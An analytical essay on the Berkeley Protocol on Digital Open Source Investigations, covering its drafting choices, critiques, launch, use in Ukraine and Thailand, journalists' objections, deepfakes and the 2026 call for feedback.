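The decision not to recommend software goes back at least to the spring of 2019, when Mehandru and Koenig argued that standards should cover broad matters, such as how to store information and preserve a chain of custody, rather than particular programs. Their article did mention several tools, including Enrique Piracés's Video Vault, which stores copies of online files, and Hunchly, which records the path of an online search. Piracés sat on the editorial committee, and Justin Seitz of Hunchly was one of the additional reviewers. Leaving products out also kept the UN from appearing to endorse a reviewer's software.

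The Protocol gives investigators duties rather than a list of programs, as a manual might have. They should record the tools they use, and either they or the developers must be able to explain any automated process in court. An annex sets out considerations for validating new tools. This approach should stay useful longer than a software guide, but a small NGO still has to find out elsewhere how to archive a video. General principles may also leave investigators unsure about a new kind of technology. For example, UC Berkeley Human Rights Center and InterJust's *Call for Feedback* asks people who use AI in investigations where they most need guidance.

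### One text for bodies with different powers

The drafters expected readers to adapt the methods to their own mandates, powers and resources. *Ethical Considerations for Open-Source Investigations into International Crimes* (Koenig, 2024) gives two examples of these differences. A police officer may need a warrant to monitor a social media page that a private researcher can watch freely. Journalists are often not allowed to disguise their identity, while human rights researchers may use an invented persona for protection.

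The rules on collection are an example of this flexibility. The drafters borrowed from European data protection law and tell investigators to collect material only if they can state a purpose for it, it is necessary for that purpose, and the collection is proportionate. They prefer item-by-item collection to bulk downloads, which may contain private data without anyone knowing. But they accept that bulk collection is sometimes appropriate, and they warn just as firmly against collecting too little. A prosecutor building one case and an archive preserving thousands of videos could both reasonably claim to have followed this advice.

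That lets many organisations use the Protocol, but makes it a weaker test of an investigator's work. The executive summary refers to "consistent and measurable standards", but a lawyer trying to show that an investigator fell short of them will often find that the text allows for the investigator's circumstances.

### Methods built for court

The drafters were less flexible about rigour. They designed the methods "around common legal standards" and acknowledged that these might be stricter than journalism or human rights advocacy traditionally requires. Investigators should document each step from finding an item to reporting on it, because someone may question their methods or call them to testify. Mehandru and Koenig had already concluded that the higher standard for trials made such documentation necessary.

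The Myanmar example supports this choice, because investigators often cannot know who will need their material, and they cannot later document a search they did not record. But it is a disadvantage for people whose work will never reach a court. *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* (2026), where OSINT means open source intelligence, argues that the Protocol does not work for reporters. The Protocol's executive summary names media outlets among the institutions investigators come from, but the lists of contributors include no news organisation, unless Bellingcat counts as one.

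### Hacked and leaked material

The drafters spent several pages on the boundary between open and closed information. A paywalled database is open if anyone can pay, but closed if the seller deals only with police or licensed private investigators. A freedom of information request to a government agency counts as an open method, but asking a company to hand over data voluntarily does not. Material on the dark web, which requires special software such as the Tor browser, is open as long as the investigator gains no unauthorized access.

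Hacked and leaked files are the hardest case to classify. As Mehandru and Koenig summarised it, the draft excluded illegally obtained information without specifying whether the investigator had to be the one who broke the law. The published text instead classifies information by whether the public can access it. Stolen emails that a hacker has posted on a public website therefore count as open, though the Protocol warns about their use.

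A year after the launch, Freeman explained the difficulty of using hacked and leaked documents. Hacking is done by an outsider without permission to see the information, and leaking by an insider who has it. International prosecutors particularly need such documents because private military communications can link a commander to what the troops did, and internal messages may be the only direct evidence of a plan. Freeman cited the acquittal of Gbagbo and Blé Goudé, in which the judges found that the prosecution had not shown the common plan it alleged. She also described the photographs of tortured prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, which a leak made public in 2004. Eleven low-ranking soldiers were convicted over the abuses. The American Civil Liberties Union obtained further photographs from the Pentagon only after twelve years of litigation. But a court that welcomes stolen documents may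 reward the theft, and the files may be false, invade someone's privacy, or contain legally protected exchanges between lawyers and clients.

Counting leaked material as open while warning about its use is a reasonable compromise, since an investigator who finds a leaked order to kill civilians can hardly ignore it. But the wording is less clear. Two paragraphs after calling leaked information technically open, the Protocol adds that privileged or classified content "may not be considered as open source" even if it meets the definition. This leaves it unclear whether a classified military order on a leak website counts as open source.

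### The objection that law dominates the field

Crawford-Holland, Smith and Williams (2025), in *Law's capture of human rights focused open-source investigation*, object to the whole approach. They see the Protocol as the leading example of "protocolisation", in which written standards increasingly determine how people investigate. They argue that standards designed for courts exclude harm that the law does not recognise and return control to professionals, although online methods had promised to let ordinary people document what was done to them.

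Crawford-Holland and colleagues begin their argument with the aims of an investigation. The Protocol defines accountability broadly enough to include truth commissions, but prescribes methods suited to trials. Courts look for an identifiable victim and perpetrator, so they deal better with a bombing than with poverty or slow environmental damage. Humanitarian law may even excuse the harm that investigators document, because it permits an attack that kills civilians if the expected deaths are not excessive compared with the military advantage. After the explosion at al-Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza on 17 October 2023, for example, news organisations and human rights groups reached competing conclusions about whether an Israeli attack or a misfired rocket from Gaza had caused it. Crawford-Holland and colleagues argue that the focus on this question drew attention away from the conditions that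 made mass death possible.

They want reform rather than abolition. They argue that the people who suffered the violence should decide what an investigation is for, and that going to court "should be a democratic decision, and not a professional default". They accept that a community might then keep information from prosecutors, even if a case collapses as a result.

The Protocol's stated purpose partly justifies its attention to the rules of evidence, since its drafters set out to help investigations that serve international justice and accountability. It does not prevent a community from investigating poverty by other means. But the drafters also wrote that investigators who follow its principles will ensure high-quality work "whatever the purpose of their investigation". Crawford-Holland and colleagues are right to object to that sentence, because it presents a legal standard as a general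 one.

Some of their other evidence is weaker. They quote a passage about people with specialised technical skills to show that the Protocol ranks technical knowledge above other kinds, but the passage concerns whether hard-to-reach material such as the dark web counts as open. They criticise the drafters for adopting a definition of open source intelligence from a 2006 US intelligence directive, but the drafters used it to distinguish intelligence from the investigations that the Protocol covers. The article also claims that the Protocol does not encourage investigators to assess the ethics of collecting and using data. But under the Protocol, investigators should consider a person's reasonable expectation of privacy, even in public material, and collect no more than they can justify. They should also credit everyone who took part, if that is safe and the person wants it. This guidance appears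 under competency and addresses one of the concerns discussed at Essex.

Koenig's later essay on ethics goes further towards the critics' position. Koenig advises investigators facing a dilemma to ask what the law allows, then what their professional code requires, and then to weigh safety, accuracy and dignity. Respecting dignity may include letting survivors help set priorities, or making sure they benefit, and seeking consent to use sensitive data. The law still comes first, although Koenig allows for an investigator who knowingly decides to ignore it. The essay appeared in 2024, before the critics' article, and shows that one of the Protocol's makers shared some of their concerns. But it came too late to shape the Protocol, which was published in 2020. The Protocol treats contact with internet users as outside its scope, so it gives little help with the conversations in which survivors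 could influence an investigation.

The critics' complaint about who was consulted is also fairly accurate. Crawford-Holland and colleagues say that nearly all the experts were legal scholars or human rights professionals. This description leaves out a few cybersecurity specialists and software developers, but the lists include no survivors' association.

Regional balance is harder to judge, because the lists give posts and not nationalities. Bachelet and Stover describe the contributors as diverse in nationality and legal background. Goldstone and Pillay are South African, Pinheiro is Brazilian, and Juan Méndez, a former UN special rapporteur on torture, is Argentine. The contributors' institutions are much less varied. Of the 47 committee members and reviewers, only three advisers, all at the University of Pretoria, held a current post at an African institution, and nobody held one at a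 Latin American institution. All three workshops took place in western Europe. Hadi Al Khatib of the Syrian Archive, who had attended the Bellagio workshop, was not on a committee or among the additional reviewers.

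## Launch, final edition and the 2026 call for feedback

### The launch and the Nuremberg film

OHCHR and the Human Rights Center launched the Protocol on 1 December 2020 at an online event about film as evidence. WITNESS, a co-host, lists the other organisers as the International Nuremberg Principles Academy, Friedrich-Alexander University Erlangen-Nürnberg (FAU) and the Memorium Nürnberger Prozesse, a museum about the Nuremberg trials. FAU's invitation *A Special Event to Honor the 75th Anniversary of Nuremberg Trials* (2020) advertised the programme as live from Courtroom 600, where the Allies tried the Nazi leaders, and on Zoom, but another FAU invitation, *Nuremberg at 75* (2020), mentioned only an introduction from the courtroom.

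The anniversary was of the day prosecutors showed an hour-long film called *The Nazi Concentration Camps*, 29 November 1945, about a week into the trial. American and British cameramen had shot the footage as the camps were liberated. According to WITNESS, General Eisenhower had ordered his troops to film partly because he expected people to dismiss the camps as propaganda or exaggeration. FAU's invitation describes the screening as the first use of film as evidence in an international trial.

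The film is only partly comparable to online video. Allied armies made it and Allied prosecutors presented it, so the court knew where it came from, whereas the Protocol mostly concerns footage by people the investigators have never met. Eisenhower's worry that people would refuse to believe real pictures is the closer parallel, and it has become more pressing since 2020.

The mayor of Nuremberg, Marcus König, and High Commissioner Michelle Bachelet gave the opening statements, and almost 400 people followed online, according to the Nuremberg Academy. On the first panel, which covered history, Navi Pillay recalled that films by the media and bystanders had alerted the world to police brutality in apartheid South Africa, and the law professor Christoph Safferling spoke about the influence of the Nuremberg trials. The second panel introduced the Protocol and discussed visual evidence from ICC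 cases and footage of atrocities in Venezuela. Klaus Rackwitz, the academy's director, argued that courts should change their practices and rules of procedure to make more use of digital evidence. The published accounts contain little of Bachelet's statement, but a later speaker, Kelly Matheson of WITNESS, credited her with saying that perpetrators also produce footage that can be used against them.

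Matheson gave the most detailed examples:

- In Guatemala, an interview from the early 1980s in which the dictator Efraín Ríos Montt boasted of controlling his forces later helped to prove his command over them.
- In Mali, journalists filmed Ahmad Al-Mahdi planning and carrying out the destruction of religious sites.
- In Syria, a forensic photographer known as Caesar shared more than 50,000 images from the regime's prisons.
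- In Yemen, the NGO Mwatana photographed the remains of a pick-up truck after an air strike that killed three women and 12 children.
- In Nigeria, volunteer lawyers used protest videos from social media to help free 337 people whom a police unit had falsely accused.

Only the Nigerian videos clearly came from social media. Caesar was an insider, and Mwatana's photographs came from the scene of the strike. The examples therefore supported the use of visual evidence in general more strongly than the use of online material. Matheson also stressed that images would never replace documents, physical evidence and witnesses.

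### From the advance version to six languages

The text released at the launch was an advance version in English. In its foreword, Bachelet and Stover promised editions in the official languages of the United Nations. The UN Digital Library's record of the final edition, by OHCHR and the Human Rights Center, is dated 2022 and has files in all six languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. The record's summary still describes the translations as forthcoming, presumably because nobody updated it.

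Other catalogues give slightly different dates. OHCHR's *Investigation Process* (2022), the UN iLibrary's entry for one chapter, dates the English edition to June 2022. OHCHR's library dates the Russian edition to 2022, while an e-book seller lists it among the UN's publications for 2023. The 2022 date for the Russian edition is more reliable because it comes from the publisher, and the seller may have recorded when it began offering the file.

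The final edition has the same seven chapters, glossary and five annexes as the advance version, and both end on page 87. The only visible difference is that the chapter on the investigation process ends on page 68 in the advance version and on page 67 in the final edition, according to the iLibrary. A small cut to the text, a new layout or a cataloguing convention could explain that. OHCHR and the Human Rights Center do not appear to have rewritten the text between 2020 and 2022, but the catalogue records would not show changes to individual sentences.

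### Ukraine, Thailand and the courts

Investigators began using the Protocol before the final edition appeared. *Ukraine May Mark A Turning Point in Documenting War Crimes* (Hendrix, 2022) reports that in March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion, Freeman was helping Ukrainian groups to standardise their work and adapt the Protocol to the war. These groups must have had the advance version. Hadi Al Khatib, by then director of Mnemonic, which archives footage of abuses in several countries, called the Protocol a key development that made such material more useful for later trials.

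The same interviews show the limits of a written standard. Freeman had found many groups that claimed to be collecting evidence for court but had no lawyers. Rebecca Hamilton, a law professor who used to work for the ICC prosecution, saw "massive over-collection" with no system for deciding how people would use the material. Eliot Higgins of Bellingcat advised saving as much as possible from the first day, because platforms and users delete content. The Protocol supports both views, since its drafters warned against collecting too much and too little. The ICC and several Ukrainian authorities had also opened separate portals for evidence, and a group that sent one video to all of them could create doubts about the video's chain of custody. A manual for investigators could not make the authorities agree on a single portal.

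Steve Kostas of the Open Society Justice Initiative, who had attended the Bellagio workshop, told Hendrix that the Protocol and the methods in use had not "really been put to the test at many proceedings yet". A search in 2026 found no court decision that cites the Protocol, and so no ruling on whether following it makes evidence more reliable. The lack of citations is weak evidence about the Protocol's influence, because judges can accept a video without naming the manual the investigator followed, and many national judgments are hard to find online.

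Courts are not obliged to follow it either. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (Dashti, 2026) describes the Protocol and two later texts, the Leiden Guidelines of 2022 and a 2024 report by the Nuremberg Academy, as useful but not legally binding. Open Society Justice Initiative's *Advocacy update* announces *Evaluating Digital Open Source Imagery*, a guide for judges and fact-finders by contributors from UC Berkeley, Mnemonic, WITNESS and other institutions. The Berkeley drafters had hoped to help judges too, but most of their guidance covers how to conduct an investigation, which is of limited use to someone who sees only the result.

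OHCHR has continued to promote the text. On 25 May 2026 it supported a two-hour session for staff of the National Human Rights Commission of Thailand, led by Omar Gomez, a former special prosecutor from Mexico who has worked on enforced disappearance cases. According to the commission's Thai-language summary (National Human Rights Commission of Thailand, 2026), staff asked about suspects held in the southern border provinces, where alleged abuse usually happens behind closed doors. They also asked about land disputes in which the complainant has only a photograph or an imprecise location, and about online campaigns against human rights defenders.

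For detention cases, Gomez advised comparing many complaints to find recurring places, units, methods and injuries, and checking information from state bodies against at least two or three other sources. This advice is sound, but much of it concerns complaints and testimony, which are not open source information. Satellite images and public maps are more directly useful for land disputes. The summary suggests that the commission could write its own guidelines and set up technical support for staff. It describes five of the Protocol's six stages of investigation, omitting the preliminary assessment, in which investigators decide whether to collect an item, although it does advise staff to gather only what they need.

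### The case for a journalists' protocol

In March 2026, the reporter Gisela Pérez de Acha argued in *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* that the Protocol was a landmark but of little use in a newsroom. She is not hostile to the Human Rights Center; she taught a course on open source reporting with Koenig at Berkeley. She complains that the Protocol "reads like a law" and prepares investigators for a trial, while a reporter may have to verify a video before a six o'clock deadline.

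The drafters were inconsistent about whether they were writing for reporters. The section on the Protocol's audience describes readers whose investigations serve "justice and accountability", and mentions courts, UN inquiries and NGOs but no news organisations. In the foreword, however, Bachelet and Stover included journalists among the investigators they hoped to help. A reporter could reasonably expect the Protocol to be meant for them, though much of it was not.

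Pérez de Acha objects to two requirements. One is data minimisation, the rule that investigators should collect only what they can justify. She argues that a reporter should ask whether a public post is relevant to the story, not whether saving it might infringe someone's legal rights. Her approach differs less from the Protocol's than she suggests, because relevance is also the Protocol's first test for collecting an item. But the Protocol's other tests also protect privacy, and a private person in a video has the same interest in that protection whether a prosecutor or a reporter saves it.

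Her objection to a formal chain of custody is more convincing. She thinks journalists should archive their material carefully, but she says holding them to a prosecutor's standard produces "compliance theater". The Protocol accepts a screenshot or PDF for internal work that will not become evidence. But a reporter may not know whether a video will become evidence. Journalists' footage helped the ICC secure Al-Mahdi's guilty plea, as Matheson said at the launch. As a modest compromise, journalists could save the original file, the web address and the time of capture, and leave more elaborate record-keeping to prosecutors.

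She proposes six rules: don't hack, don't break the law, don't publish private details in order to harass people, don't exploit sources, check facts, and verify before publishing. Verification establishes where and when someone took a picture, while fact-checking establishes what it shows. She illustrates the difference with a 2017 Bellingcat investigation that located an execution site and noted what looked like bloodstains in satellite images. Finding the site did not prove that the stains were blood; that would have required a witness or a physical test. She leaves open whether a reporter may use a false identity to enter a closed group. The sample answers in the workbook that followed the Essex workshop were also split on this question.

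### Deepfakes and generative AI

The cover of the advance version is a deepfake, a realistic image fabricated with AI. OHCHR and the Human Rights Center acknowledge on the copyright page that Ahmed Elgamal made the fake satellite picture with an AI platform called Playform. The drafters clearly knew about the risks of deepfakes, since Koenig had published a 2019 article in which, according to Dashti, she warned that they could be used to undermine trust in genuine open source evidence.

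The Protocol's guidance on manipulation is more general. Investigators should examine the source, the file and the content, then check whether the three are consistent. If an account's owner claims to be reporting from a country, the account's other posts should suggest that the owner is there. A forensic examination of the file may reveal alterations. The content should match facts that the investigator can establish separately, such as the weather that day. The glossary defines artificial intelligence and machine learning but not deepfakes, and the verification section does not treat wholly synthetic files as a separate problem.

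Much of this advice still works. In March 2026 the Tehran Times posted a picture of what it claimed was destroyed American radar equipment at a base in Qatar. According to the Taipei Times (2026), researchers identified it as an AI-altered Google Earth image of a base in Bahrain, taken the year before. Comparing the picture with other satellite images of the base in Qatar, as the Protocol recommends for establishing a location, would expose that kind of forgery. If the forger had added the damage to a picture of the right base, an investigator would have needed another image from the same few days to expose the forgery.

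Preservation gives less protection against forgery. The Protocol's section on archiving defines a file as authentic if it has not changed since collection, and the drafters noted that courts use the word differently. A hash can prove authenticity only in the archival sense, so an investigator could correctly preserve a forged file. Dashti points out that a video generated entirely by AI may have an orderly record of upload and storage.

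Dashti is more concerned with the opposite problem, in which a party dismisses a genuine video by suggesting that AI made it. He calls this "synthetic doubt". Raising the suspicion costs almost nothing, while answering it may require the original device, platform records and expert witnesses. ICC judges have not yet ruled on such an objection, so he proposes a procedure in three steps:

1. The party presenting the video shows where it came from and gives basic grounds for thinking it authentic.
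2. The party challenging it identifies a specific reason for doubt, rather than merely pointing out that deepfakes exist.
3. The judges order as much further examination as the reason justifies.

The second step is delicate when the accused challenges a video, because the ICC's statute forbids shifting the burden of proof to the defence. Dashti answers that the accused would only have to explain why the video needs a closer look, not prove that it was fake. That seems fair if judges keep the threshold low, since defence teams may lack access to the original file or money for an expert. Software that claims to detect AI-generated media would not resolve the dispute, because it can wrongly flag a real video that a platform has compressed. The careful record that the Protocol recommends would help with the first step, though it cannot remove every doubt about what happened before the upload.

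The drafters wrote less about investigators' own use of AI. They warned of bias when investigators process data with methods such as deep learning, and their rule about explaining automated processes in court also applies to AI. ChatGPT appeared two years after the launch. An investigator can now use a language model to summarise thousands of posts, translate them and suggest connections between accounts, but would struggle to explain to a judge why the model left out a particular post.

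*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of such tools, covers systems that retrieve documents or carry out tasks on their own and found that none of these had been designed to produce legally admissible results. One cited its sources with 96% accuracy. According to the survey, the remaining 4% is manageable for intelligence analysts, who review the output, but unacceptable for evidence that an opponent will challenge. An investigator could still use such a system to find leads and then check each original post. This would keep the model's mistakes out of the evidence but would not reveal what the model had missed.

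AI has also become something to investigate. *Turning OSINV inside the machine* (Di Salvo, 2026) describes journalists who use open source methods to study the bot networks and generative AI systems that spread falsehoods, as well as to check individual pictures.

### The call for feedback

By 9 November 2026, UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center was inviting users to give feedback on the Protocol through an online form. It runs the consultation with InterJust, in cooperation with OHCHR. The Center and InterJust explain that tools, platforms and the law have changed considerably since 2020, and that generative AI is now part of many investigators' daily work.

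They want to know who applies the Protocol and how, where it falls short, and what has changed since the launch. People who use AI in their investigations can say where they most need guidance. The form takes about 15 minutes, every question is optional, and respondents can attach documents. Anyone with concerns about using the form can contact the center by email or through Signal, an encrypted messaging service.

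The questions about practice could provide missing evidence of how much the Protocol is used, since the public evidence consists largely of training sessions and remarks by people close to the project. But a voluntary form will mostly reach people who already know the Protocol. A reporter who stopped reading the Protocol partway through, or a defence lawyer who has never heard of it, is less likely to reply.

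The organisers promise to review the answers and use them "to inform future guidance" for investigators and the institutions that rely on their work, but they do not promise a revised Protocol. A new edition would not be unusual, since the Minnesota and Istanbul protocols were both revised, but the organisers could equally publish a supplement on AI and leave the 2022 text as it is. The introduction to the form gives no closing date or publication schedule, and a news search found no later announcement.
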